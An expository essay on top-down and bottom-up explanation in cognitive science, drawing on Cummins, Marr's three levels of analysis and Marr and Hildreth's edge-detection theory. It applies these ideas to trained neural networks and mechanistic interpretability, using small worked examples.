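# Top-down and bottom-up explanation of cognitive capacities, and its application to trained neural networks

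## Capacities, explanations and trained networks

Top-down and bottom-up explanation are two strategies for finding out how a system does what it does. A top-down researcher starts from a capacity, such as seeing depth or multiplying, and looks for an organisation that would have it. A bottom-up researcher starts from parts, such as nerve cells or simplified models of them, and tries to work out how they could produce the capacity. The philosopher Robert Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, compared the two and classed research on artificial neural networks as bottom-up. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which are adjusted by an automatic procedure called training. Cummins noted that people can therefore build a network that does a task nobody knows how to program, and may afterwards have little idea how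 it does the task. Today's language models are networks of this kind, so this puzzle about method in psychology has become a practical problem for engineers.

### What needs explaining

Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. For the tides, the explanandum is the daily rise and fall of the sea, and the explanans is the moon's gravity. Cummins complains that people who think about psychology keep presenting an explanandum as an explanans. He blames Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 doctrine that a scientist explains an event by deducing it from a law of nature and the starting conditions. Cummins thinks a law of psychology only describes what happens, and that this description itself needs explaining.

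Harry McGurk and John MacDonald, for example, played a voice saying "ba-ba" over film of a mouth saying "ga-ga". About 98% of adults and 80% of preschool children reported "da-da", according to the review *Visual Influences on Auditory Behavioral, Neural, and Perceptual Processes*. This regularity, known as the McGurk effect, is robust. But a listener who asks why she heard "da-da" and is told it was the McGurk effect learns only that most other people hear it too.

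Cummins thinks the doctrine survives partly because people confuse explaining with predicting. Sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and Newton's explanation did not improve the predictions. Conversely, the mechanics that explain a falling leaf's path are well known, but nobody can work out where it will land.

On this account, psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth, learning a language, planning, and working out what someone else is thinking. In *Theory Before the Test*, van Rooij and Baggio (2021) adopt this idea and define a capacity as a more or less reliable ability to turn an initial state (the input) into a resulting state (the output). Specifying a capacity means saying which inputs lead to which outputs under which conditions. Multiplication can be specified in one line, because every pair of whole numbers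 *a* and *b* maps to the number *ab*. Nobody has written a comparable specification for understanding Chinese. Psychologists did not need an experiment to discover that people can understand Chinese, but they did need one to discover the McGurk effect.

### Two multipliers

Cummins uses two machines that multiply to distinguish capacities from effects. M1 uses the method of partial products that children learn at school, and M2 uses repeated addition. M2 computes 12 × 32 by adding up twelve 32s and 24 × 32 by adding up twenty-four, which takes about twice as long. M1 takes roughly the same time on both problems, because it adds two partial products in each case: 64 and 320 for the first, 128 and 640 for the second. M1 slows down when the multiplier gains a digit, as from 99 to 100, while M2 needs only one more addition for that change.

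Both machines have the capacity to multiply. M2 also shows what Cummins calls the linearity effect: its computing time grows in proportion to the multiplier. The growth is a by-product of the way M2 multiplies and no part of multiplying, which makes it an incidental effect. (The online text of the paper has M1 for M2 in three sentences about this effect; the argument works only with M2.)

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a regularity is incidental. Cummins adds a third machine, M3, which computes products, computes how long a repeated-addition machine would have taken, and withholds its answer until that time has passed. M3 shows the same timing pattern but produces it by exercising a second capacity. An experimenter might expose M3 by disabling the timer while the multiplier kept working, or by trying numbers so large that computing the delay took longer than the delay itself.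 Psychologists had the same dispute about mental imagery. People take longer to judge a shape the further they have to rotate it mentally. Some psychologists thought this was a side effect of rotating something like a picture, while others attributed it to a capacity to estimate how long a real rotation would take.

M1 and M2 are weakly equivalent, a term that Dawson's chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* (2022) traces to the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent when they produce the same outputs from the same inputs but by different steps. They are strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Weak equivalence is easy to achieve. Cummins cites a proof by Smolensky, Legendre and Miyata that for any parser (a program that finds the grammatical structure of sentences) written in a particular programming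 language, one can construct a neural network that gives the same parses. No one could then tell from the parses alone whether the parser or the network had produced them.

Incidental effects such as response times can, at least sometimes, show which procedure a person uses. Van Rooij and Baggio point out that an experimenter could ask someone to multiply pairs of numbers and check whether the response times fit M1, M2 or some other procedure. Saul Sternberg did something similar for memory in the 1960s, in an experiment that Dawson describes. Participants memorised a short list and then judged whether a given item had been on it. They would give the same answers whether they searched the whole list every time or stopped on finding the item. A search that stops early covers half the list on average when the item is there, so response times for "yes" answers should rise half as steeply with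 list length as those for "no" answers. If participants always search the whole list, the two should rise equally steeply, which is what Sternberg found.

Inferences of this sort depend on an assumption about the hardware. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that processing times cannot decide between computational models unless the types of state in the models correspond to types of brain state. For example, if someone built M2 with thousands of adders working in parallel, it would still multiply by adding copies of a number, but most of the linearity effect would disappear. An experimenter timing it could well conclude that it multiplies some other way.

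### Taking a capacity apart

M1 and M2 both explain how a system multiplies, using what Cummins calls functional analysis. The analyst breaks a capacity into simpler capacities that amount to the original one when the system exercises them in an organised order. Cummins illustrates this with an assembly line. No worker can build a car, but each can do one or two simple jobs, and together they produce a car by doing those jobs in the right order. The list of jobs and their order explain how the line builds a car.

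Cummins warns against assuming that each part of a capacity belongs to a separate part of the system, as each job on an assembly line belongs to a separate worker. A cook's capacity to bake a cake breaks down into capacities to measure, mix and heat, all of which belong to the whole cook. Multiplying 27 by 32 on paper breaks down into steps such as multiplying 2 by 7 and adding 5 and 1 (in the tens column, when adding 54 and 810). The person does each of these steps, and as far as anyone knows, no part of the brain has the job of adding 5 and 1. Analysing a capacity is therefore a different activity from analysing a system, although the two analyses tend to correspond in cars and radios.

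For Cummins, such an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind from it, because more of the explanation then comes from how they are organised. On this view, saying that people multiply by using an inner multiplier explains nothing, because it assumes the capacity it is meant to explain.

The analysis also has to stop, at capacities simple enough to explain physically. Dawson connects this with an old objection by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, that if every mental process needs simpler mental processes to explain it, the explaining never ends. The analysis of colour vision did reach a physical explanation. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz explained colour vision by three kinds of detector, most sensitive to red, green and blue, and he conceded that he had no anatomical evidence for them. Twentieth-century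 physiologists found three kinds of cone cell in the retina, with pigments that respond most strongly at the wavelengths his theory required.

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, draw a stronger conclusion than Cummins. They hold that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structure left out, and that filling in that structure turns it into a full mechanistic explanation. Cummins agrees that a complete theory must show how the system realises the capacity. He denies only that each step of the analysis must match a single part of the system. His view is the more cautious starting point for neural networks.

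### Leibniz's gap

Helmholtz's lack of anatomical evidence is an instance of what Cummins calls the realisation problem. A functional analysis describes a system in one vocabulary (multiplying, remembering, detecting red), while inspecting the system yields descriptions in another (cells, voltages, pigments). The problem is to say which items in the second vocabulary realise which items in the first. In psychology, Cummins calls the gap between the two vocabularies Leibniz's gap, after a passage in which Leibniz imagines a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk around in it as in a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another, and "never find anything to explain a perception".

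Leibniz meant his mill argument to refute materialism, and scholars still disagree about how it works (Duncan, *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*). Cummins takes from it only the difficulty it raises. He sees no general mystery about realisation, because engineers solve the problem whenever they design and build a device to do a job. But nobody has the design for the brain, so a psychologist who has found a way to compute what the brain computes still needs some reason to think that the brain does it that way.

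### Units, weights and training

The same gap exists for trained networks, which people made. A network consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit holds one number, called its activation. The first layer holds the input as numbers, such as the brightness of every point in a picture. Each unit in a later layer multiplies the activation of every unit in the previous layer by the weight of the connection between the two, adds up the results and a constant of its own, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The activations of the last layer are the output, and the layers between the first and last are called hidden layers.

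The weights start out as random numbers, so the untrained network does nothing useful. To train it, engineers need a training set, which in the simplest case is a collection of inputs paired with their correct responses. They also choose a loss, a formula that combines the network's errors into one number that is higher when the errors are larger. Gradient descent then calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many times over the training set.

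A network with one weight *w* can illustrate the arithmetic. Its output is *w* times the input, and its training set holds one pair, input 2 and correct response 6. With *w* = 1, the output is 2, the error is −4, and the loss is 16 if the designer has chosen the squared error. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is twice the error times the input, or −16. The designer also sets a step size, say 0.05, so *w* increases by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss 5.76. Another step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring *w* arbitrarily close to 3.

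Nobody wrote the instruction "multiply by three", but in this case we can recover it by looking at the weight. Large language models have billions of weights. An engineer can print out every one of them, but like Leibniz's visitor, she would see the parts without seeing how they explain what the whole does.

### Two things called "architecture"

The pair in the example (2 in, 6 out) would also fit the rule "add 4". Training could not have found that rule, because a single multiplication cannot add a constant. The designer sets the layers, units and connections before training, and these limit what training can find. Machine-learning engineers call them the architecture. Psychologists have used the same word for a system's built-in basic operations, and Cummins uses it in two senses within two sentences, saying that top-down researchers look for an architecture that would have the capacity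 and bottom-up researchers start with one. In a trained network, these two senses refer to different things. "Wiring" is a clearer name for what the designer sets, and "internal organisation" for the algorithm and representations that the trained weights realise.

One wiring can support more than one internal organisation. For example, a network with two binary inputs, two hidden units and one output can use different methods to output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. With one set of weights, the first hidden unit adds the inputs, the second computes the same sum minus one (or zero, if that is negative), and the output is the first unit minus twice the second. This network counts the ones and corrects the result when there are two. With another set of weights, one hidden unit computes how far the first input exceeds the second, the other computes how far the second input exceeds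 the first, and the output adds these two amounts. This network compares the inputs instead of counting the ones.

| Inputs | Hidden units when counting | Output | Hidden units when comparing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

On these four inputs the two networks are weakly equivalent. Both have a loss of zero, so gradient descent would stop at either, and nothing in the wiring or the training set favours one over the other. Response times cannot distinguish them either, because each network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, so neither shows a linearity effect. Examining the hidden units would distinguish them, as would testing an input from outside the training set. For 0.5 and 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network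 outputs 0.

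## Marr's three levels and the meanings of "top-down" and "bottom-up"

The counting network and the comparing network compute the same thing by different methods. Psychologists usually describe such differences in terms borrowed from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) listed three kinds of question that a researcher must answer to understand an information-processing machine completely: what it computes and why, which representation and algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the algorithm. Researchers now call these the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels. The name "computational" can mislead, because the steps of the computation belong to the algorithmic level.

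### The cash register

Marr's example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. At the computational level, the register adds. Addition takes a pair of numbers to a single number, such as 3 and 4 to 7, however people write the numbers and whatever method they use to add them. Marr also wants to know why a register should add prices and not, say, multiply them. He answers with four things that shoppers expect of a bill:

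- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price unchanged.
- The order in which the cashier takes the goods makes no difference.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference.
- Buying an item and then returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Multiplication fails because one free item would make the whole bill zero. Marr states that only addition meets all four conditions, but as rules of algebra they allow other functions. A register that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would also meet them, and would charge about $4.50 for a $3 item and a $4 item. The condition about piles excludes this register only if we take it literally, so that a shopper who pays $3 and then $4 has spent $7. But that reading already uses addition to combine the two payments. Marr is still right that the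 demands of a task can explain why a machine computes one function and not another, and that nobody could get that explanation from the machine's wiring alone.

Cummins equates specifying a capacity with what Marr called the computational problem, so the "what" at the computational level is the explanandum. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, a 2023 review, likewise says that the computational level describes what needs a mechanistic explanation and the other two levels describe the mechanism.

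At the algorithmic level, Marr asks how the register represents numbers and which procedure it follows. Most registers use decimal digits and add from the right, carrying when a column exceeds 9. To add 37 and 45, the register adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 1, 3 and 4 to get 8, which gives 82. It could also use binary, in which 37 is 100101. Each representation makes some information easy to find and other information harder to find. For example, powers of ten are easier to recognize in decimal than powers of two, and the reverse is true in binary. The same representation can usually be used with several algorithms. M1 and M2, the two multiplying machines, compute the same function but differ at the algorithmic level, as any two weakly equivalent systems do.

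The implementational level concerns the physical device. A child adding on paper may follow the same carrying procedure as the register, but the child uses a brain and a pencil while the register uses transistors. Marr also gives the example of a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It plays tic-tac-toe by a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

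Marr calls the three levels "coupled, but only loosely". Hardware makes some algorithms more practical than others. The brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as logic gates, so algorithms that do many things at once suit the brain better. Later in *Vision* (1982), Marr asks whether the levels are really independent and answers "Not really", though he thinks the computational theory depends little on the other two. According to He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), the constraints run in both directions: knowing the problem narrows the search for an algorithm, and knowing the parts rules out algorithms that those parts could not run. Some phenomena belong mainly to one level. The afterimage from staring at a light bulb, for instance, has more to do with the physical mechanisms of the eye than with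 what vision is for.

### Why Marr started at the top

Marr recommended answering the computational questions first. In a passage that the philosopher Carlos Zednik quotes in *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, Marr conceded that algorithms and mechanisms are more accessible to experimenters. But he thought people understand an algorithm more readily by studying the problem it solves than by studying the hardware it runs on. He compared this to studying bird flight, where a researcher should begin with aerodynamics rather than feathers.

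Marr had seen early computer vision researchers develop methods without first defining the problem. Researchers such as Azriel Rosenfeld would take a new trick for finding edges, run it on some images and look at the result. They produced ingenious edge detectors but rarely compared them. Nobody could try to prove that one was the best, because nobody had said precisely what an edge detector should do.

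Edwin Land and John McCann, by contrast, began their work on colour with a definite question: how can a viewer separate the changes in an image caused by surfaces from those caused by lighting? Lighting usually changes gradually across a scene, whereas the boundary of an object often produces a sharp change. Filtering out the gradual changes should therefore leave those due to the surfaces. Marr came to think this account of colour vision was wrong, but he still presented it as the right kind of account because it stated what the system computes and which facts about the world make the method work.

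Researchers can accept Marr's three levels without accepting his advice about the order in which to study them. According to *A Critical Perspective*, neuroscientists largely accept the levels but disagree a good deal about how to design research around them.

### Kinds of question and sizes of part

The word "level" has another meaning in neuroscience, which is easy to confuse with Marr's. Molecules make up cells, cells make up networks, and networks make up brain regions. These are levels of organisation, and they differ in the size of the parts. Marr's levels of analysis differ in the kind of question asked. Zednik points out that a researcher can often ask all three of Marr's questions at any one level of organisation. (The footnote in which he separates the two kinds of level has their definitions the wrong way round.)

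For example, William Newsome and colleagues recorded single cells in a visual area of monkeys' brains while the monkeys judged the motion of dots on a screen. The activity of single cells matched the monkeys' judgements well, and the researchers proposed that each cell solves the same detection problem as the whole monkey. This claim belongs to the computational level because it is about what a cell computes, even though a cell is a very small part of the brain. Moving from a brain region to a cell does not by itself bring a researcher closer to the implementational level. Similarly, one can ask what a single logic gate in the cash register computes, as well as what the whole machine computes.

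In *Levels of biological plausibility*, Bradley Love describes widespread confusion about what a level is, which he thinks leads people to make misplaced claims about which data are fundamental. The confusion also makes "bottom-up" ambiguous, since the bottom may be the smallest parts or the last of Marr's three questions.

### What each strategy holds fixed

Cummins calls the top-down strategy "explanandum driven" because the researcher starts with a capacity and looks for a way to organise a computation that would give a system that capacity. He calls the bottom-up strategy "explanans driven" because the researcher starts with specified building blocks and looks for a way to make them perform the task.

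In Marr's terms, top-down research starts at the computational level. Cummins doubts that anyone can do it in the pure form Marr described. Graduate students usually join a research group that already favours some architecture, and their job is to extend that architecture to a new capacity. So most researchers who call themselves top-down are committed to an architecture before they start studying the capacity.

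### Other things people call top-down

In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) distinguishes between using "top-down" and "bottom-up" to describe methods of research, which he mainly discusses, and using them to describe models or features of models. Someone who calls a model of speech perception "top-down" usually means that information in it flows from stored knowledge towards the incoming sound, while in "bottom-up" processing it flows from the sound upwards. Dennett says that people need both kinds of processing to understand speech, because what they hear depends partly on what they expect.

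Hunt (2001), in the commentary *Dennett*, quotes one of Dennett's examples, in which the makers of a chess program with a speech recogniser demonstrated it to Pentagon officials. The general who was to play white cleared his throat at the microphone, and the computer interpreted the noise as "Pawn to King-4". Dennett's diagnosis is too much top-down processing and not enough bottom-up. The diagnosis concerns how the program handled sound, and would be the same whichever strategy its designers had followed.

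An explanation can be top-down even when the process it explains is bottom-up. Marr's method was top-down, but his theory of vision was bottom-up, as Edvaldsson (2001) remarks in another commentary on Dennett's paper, because it aimed to get as much as possible out of the image without help from stored knowledge. Similarly, the counting network is bottom-up in the sense that activations pass only from the inputs to the output, but a researcher can still explain it top-down by starting from what it computes.

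The terms can also describe the order in which people design things. In ordinary engineering, which Dennett calls forward engineering, designers start with what a client wants and work down to the parts, though they may persuade her to change her mind along the way. Reverse engineering starts with a finished object and works out the considerations behind its design. Dennett gives the example of Raytheon engineers who want to compete with a General Electric product, so they buy several, take them apart and ask why each wire and each layer of insulation is there. Engineers can do this kind of top-down research on a product they didn't design. Marr did it on vision, which nobody designed, though Dennett thinks natural selection makes this harder because it sets no goals in advance.

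A student who had read the paper asked the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad whether one of the two approaches was forward engineering and the other reverse. Harnad replied in *Re: Forward vs. Reverse Engineering* (1996) that both are reverse engineering and that, like crews boring a tunnel from opposite sides of a mountain, they may not meet in the middle. He added that "bottom-up" can also mean working from the brain to the mind, or from the senses and movement to "higher" functions such as reasoning, with "top-down" meaning the opposite direction in each case.

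Harnad considers neural networks better suited to a bottom-up approach because they can start with sensory input. Cummins calls them bottom-up because their designers start with the parts. Both reasons apply to a network that recognises photographs, but only Cummins's applies to a text-only language model, which has no sensory input in Harnad's sense.

### Building and measuring

Even as a name for a research strategy, "bottom-up" covers two projects. Cummins has in mind a researcher who chooses simplified, brain-like parts and tries to build something with a given capacity from them. Connectionists, psychologists who model the mind with artificial neural networks, work this way. Zednik is mainly interested in researchers who study an existing system. They measure its parts, for instance by recording from single cells or scanning a brain, and try to reconstruct how those parts produce the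 system's behaviour.

The two projects address different questions. A builder who succeeds has shown that a system made from parts of a certain kind can have the capacity, but not that a brain uses its parts in the same way. Someone who measures a brain studies the right system from the start but may collect many measurements without finding out how the brain does anything. Researchers have had a complete map of the nerve cells and connections of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and He and colleagues point out that the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves.

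Eduardo Izquierdo and Randall Beer combined building and measuring to study how this worm finds its way to the source of a chemical while swinging from side to side. They began with the measured map and cut it down to a small network of cells that seemed likely to matter. They put this network into a simulated worm in a simulated environment, used artificial evolution to search for settings that made the worm steer reliably, and compared its movements with those of real worms. Zednik counts this as bottom-up research, and it is under either definition. But while the cells and connections came from measurement, the settings came from a search for anything that worked, so a real worm's nervous system may use different settings even if the movements match. Izquierdo and Beer therefore offered their network as a source of predictions to test on the worm.

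Engineers build a neural network by choosing its wiring and training it to do a task. Usually, other researchers later measure its activations and weights to find out how it does the task. This measuring is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. He and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability bottom-up. They reserve "top-down" for representation engineering, in which researchers look for the internal states that represent a given concept and edit them. Representation engineering starts from a concept rather than a capacity, so it is top-down in a slightly different sense from Cummins's.

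### Applying the levels to a trained network

Marr's three questions are easy to ask about a cash register because its designers could have answered them. For a trained network, one must first decide whether to ask them about the learning process or the resulting network.

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, ask them about learning. Their first case is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. One can state this goal with the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of what follows. In a simplified form, leaving out chance, it is

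*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the immediate reward, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. The last term is the value of the best action in the next situation, *s*′.

At the algorithmic level, DQN uses Q-learning, which repeatedly moves its estimates towards agreement with this equation. Suppose DQN values an action at 5, takes it, earns 1 point and values the best next action at 8. With a discount of 0.9, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so Q-learning raises the estimate from 5 towards 8.2. An alternative algorithm, SARSA, would use the value of the action the program actually takes next, which may not be the best one. Hamrick and Mohamed place the software choices at the implementational level, including the network's wiring and the memory of past moves from which the program learns.

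They then analyse the part of DQN that processes the screen, which is a convolutional network (one that applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image). Its goal is to turn images into a compact description that stays the same when objects shift position. The convolutional network is now the algorithm for achieving that goal, and the implementation is the code and chips that run it. The same network therefore counts as implementation in one analysis and as algorithm in the other. Hamrick and Mohamed present this as a strength of the levels, because researchers can zoom in and out. But it also means that the network's level depends on which system and which task are under analysis.

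They illustrate the levels with the criticism that DQN does not really know what a ball or a paddle is. The critic might mean that the goal is wrong, since the program only has to earn points and not to discover objects. Or he might mean that a convolutional network is a poor way of representing separate objects. He might also mean that no state inside the trained network keeps track of the ball. We cannot tell from the Bellman equation or the Q-learning algorithm whether this last claim is true.

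Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, make this objection in general terms. They find the analysis of DQN useful for questioning the choices that go into training, but unrelated to what the trained network represents or which algorithm it has learned. (Likewise, a teacher's method for teaching addition is not the method her pupil uses to add.) They also argue that one cannot simply apply Marr's questions to the trained network. Without some interpretation of its internal states, the answers are trivial: the representations are lists of activations, and the algorithm is the forward pass, the sequence of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. These answers are true of every network of this kind and do not explain what the activations stand for.

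Davies and Khakzar therefore divide interpretation into two tasks, which correspond to the two halves of Marr's algorithmic level. Semantic interpretation means working out what a network's internal states represent, and algorithmic interpretation means working out which operations the network performs on those representations. The counting network is small enough to show why this division matters.

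| Level | Learning process | Finished network, uninterpreted | Finished network, interpreted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Find weights with a low loss on four examples | Output 1 when exactly one input is 1 | Output 1 when exactly one input is 1 |
| Algorithmic | Gradient descent | Multiply by weights, add, turn negatives into zero | Count the ones, and subtract two if there are two |
| Implementational | Wiring, step size and software | Software and chips | Units and weights |

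The uninterpreted description of the comparing network would be the same, except for the numbers. We need an interpretation to say that one network counts and the other compares. Interpretation also moves the forward pass down a level, so that its multiplications and additions implement the algorithm instead of being the algorithm themselves.

This may be part of what Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) mean in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* when they say that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementational levels. They expect that explanations of such systems may have components at both levels. The counting network needs such an explanation when its inputs are not whole numbers. "Count the ones" gives no answer for the inputs 0.5 and 0.5. To explain why the network outputs 1, we have to look at the units. The first adds the inputs to get 1, the second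 stays at 0, and the output is 1 minus twice 0. In a cash register, by contrast, the rule for carrying determines the total for any prices that fit in the register, so we need to look at the transistors only if one breaks.

An earlier version of Marr's scheme would reduce the confusion a little. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) had four levels, including one for the mechanisms an algorithm relies on and another for the hardware that realises them. In a trained network, the units and weights would be the mechanism and the chips would be the hardware. The chips matter very little to most explanations, since the same network can run on many kinds. So when researchers say they are working from the bottom of a network, they nearly always mean its units and weights. Cummins's bottom-up designer starts instead from the wiring, before the weights have their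 final values.

The "top" of a network is also ambiguous. Ku and colleagues take it to be the training objective, which for a language model is mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), because people wrote the objective and so it is one of the few things about the system that they understand well. But someone who wants to know how a language model multiplies starts from a capacity that the objective does not specify. Both approaches are top-down, but they lead to different work. A researcher who starts from the objective can ask what kinds of behaviour training would have favoured, while one who starts from the capacity can ask which algorithms would multiply, and then whether the weights realise any of them.

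## Starting from the capacity: the top-down strategy

A top-down researcher chooses a capacity, specifies it as a function from inputs to outputs, breaks the function into steps simple enough to program, and then looks for the parts of the brain that carry out those steps. Marr and Hildreth (1980) did all of this for one small part of vision in *Theory of Edge Detection*. They could run their theory on photographs, but they had to guess which cells in the brain might carry it out.

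### Finding edges

Marr had complained that nobody had said what an edge detector should do, so he and Hildreth began with the purpose of early vision. The eye receives patterns of brightness, but the viewer needs to know how far away surfaces are, which way they face, how they are lit and how much light they reflect. Marr and Hildreth therefore specified an early stage of vision that takes the brightness at every point of an image and produces a description for later stages to use. The description lists edges, bars, blobs and line endings, with details such as position, orientation and contrast.

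To produce it, they needed a way to find sudden changes in brightness. The table shows how this works for a row of six points with an edge in the middle.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Second difference | | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 | |

The second difference at a point is the sum of its two neighbours' brightnesses minus twice its own. This is 2 + 8 − 4 = 6 at point 3 and 2 + 8 − 16 = −6 at point 4. The sign changes between points 3 and 4, where the brightness jumps. Marr and Hildreth call such a change of sign a zero-crossing.

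A steady change in lighting across the row does not affect the result. If the light grows stronger by 1 from each point to the next, the row becomes 2, 3, 4, 11, 12, 13, and the second differences are still 0, 6, −6, 0. But a speck too small to matter can produce zero-crossings. The row 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 has second differences of 1, −2 and 1, which cross zero twice. Marr and Hildreth therefore blur the image first, replacing the brightness at each point with a weighted average of the brightness around it. They use several filters of different widths because a soft shadow changes over a much greater distance than a scratch, and no single amount of blurring suits every edge.

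They chose a bell-shaped blur, known as a Gaussian, because it is the best compromise between two conflicting demands. Each filter should respond only to changes of roughly one size. It should also draw only on nearby points, because the things that cause changes in brightness, such as creases, contours and shadows, have definite places in the scene.

In a two-dimensional image, the second difference depends on the direction in which one measures it. Marr and Hildreth avoid measuring in many directions by using the Laplacian, which adds together the second derivatives (the continuous version of second differences) along two perpendicular directions. The total is the same whichever perpendicular pair one chooses. They proved that its zero-crossings fall in the right places if the brightness of the blurred image changes evenly along the edge, which is approximately true of most images. Blurring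 and then taking the Laplacian amounts to applying one filter:

∇²*G*(*r*) = −(1/π*σ*⁴) (1 − *r*²/2*σ*²) exp(−*r*²/2*σ*²)

Here *σ* sets the width of the blur, and the formula gives the weight of a point at distance *r* from the centre of the filter. The weights change sign at *r* = *σ*√2, so the filter compares a small disc with the ring around it.

A zero-crossing is only a feature of the filtered image, and Marr insists that calling it an edge requires a justification. His justification is that a physical edge has one location, so it should produce zero-crossings at the same place in filters of neighbouring sizes. The program therefore treats zero-crossings that coincide across these filters as one edge, while those that don't coincide probably have different causes. For instance, a soft shadow across a printed page would show up in the wide filters, and the letters would show up in the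 narrow ones.

### From the filter to the cells

Signals from the eye reach the visual cortex through a relay in the brain called the lateral geniculate nucleus. Some cells in the eye and the relay, called on-centre cells, fire when a small disc of the image is brighter than the ring around it. Off-centre cells fire when the disc is darker. Physiologists had already described the eye's cells as subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one, which gives nearly the same filter as Marr and Hildreth's. The two filters match best when the wide Gaussian is about 1.6 times as wide as the narrow one. Experiments on human vision had suggested a ratio of 1.75 for its finer filters.

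Marr and Hildreth proposed that one class of geniculate cells, the X cells, carries the filtered image. In the row of six points, an off-centre cell at point 3 and an on-centre cell at point 4 would both fire. A third cell that fired only when both did would detect the zero-crossing between them. A cell fed by several such pairs side by side would detect a short piece of edge at a particular orientation. Marr and Hildreth suggested that some of the cortex's simple cells, which respond to lines and edges at particular orientations, work this way.

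The evidence for the filter was better than the evidence for the detectors. Marr compared the responses his theory predicted for X cells with published recordings for an edge, a thin bar and a wide bar, and the shapes agreed well. For the simple cells, he and Hildreth mainly had evidence against a rival proposal, that these cells compute the second derivative themselves. That would require only three or four orientations, whereas simple cells divide the range into about twelve. This does not show that simple cells detect zero-crossings. Zednik calls Marr and Hildreth's proposal entirely speculative, because it came from thinking about how a brain might detect zero-crossings and not from knowledge of the cells. Marr and Hildreth admitted that nobody knew whether simple cells do this, and that their model left out the strong preference many of these cells have for one direction of motion. *Directional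 selectivity and its use in early visual processing* (Marr and Ullman, 1981) extended the model to cover motion.

### What top-down researchers assume

Cummins identifies three assumptions behind the top-down strategy and a precondition for its success. One assumption is that psychological capacities are computable, which means that some step-by-step procedure would give the right output for every input. Cummins calls this daring. He claims that the equations for most changing systems in nature do not specify a computable function, and that this is true even of three bodies moving under Newton's laws. The three-body example is weaker than he suggests. No simple formula gives the positions of three bodies in general, but a computer given their exact starting positions and velocities can calculate their later positions step by step, to any desired precision, at least until two of them collide.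 A program could also approximate a brain process of this kind.

A more serious worry is that a system can behave according to a computable rule without computing anything. *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia* (Dennett, 1989) repeats the standard example that planets do not compute their orbits, although we can. The top-down strategy requires that the brain actually compute the function, and programming the function on a computer cannot establish that it does.

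Top-down researchers also assume that they can specify a capacity before they analyse it. Cummins offers chess as a counterexample. No single function from the current position to the position after the next move defines intelligent chess, because good players make different moves in the same position, and the same player may choose differently on another day. A great many functions would qualify as intelligent chess. Cummins concludes that in practice one can specify a chess function only by writing an algorithm that computes it.

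If Cummins is right, researchers have trouble comparing explanations. Two chess programs that choose different moves compute different functions, so they are not rival explanations of one capacity. Data such as players' thinking times may show which program models people more accurately. But he points out that a theory can fit all the data without describing the mechanism, so fitting the data better is not enough to make one explanation better than another.

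One reply is to specify a relation instead of a function, so that one position can have several acceptable moves. For example, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly, so we could accept any move that preserves that result. We can state this without describing an algorithm, but it specifies perfect chess, which no human plays. We could instead require a player to beat opponents of a certain strength, but that specifies how well someone plays, not which moves they make. The reply therefore only partly works, and the same difficulty arises with conversation, since most remarks have many sensible answers.

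Edge detection is an easier case than chess but a harder one than multiplication. Marr and Hildreth say that the concept of an edge is partly visual and partly physical. They define the visual part, a change in brightness, by the zero-crossings their own analysis uses, so they did not specify this part of the capacity first. But the border of a table or a shadow exists whichever algorithm is used, so researchers can use it to compare edge detectors.

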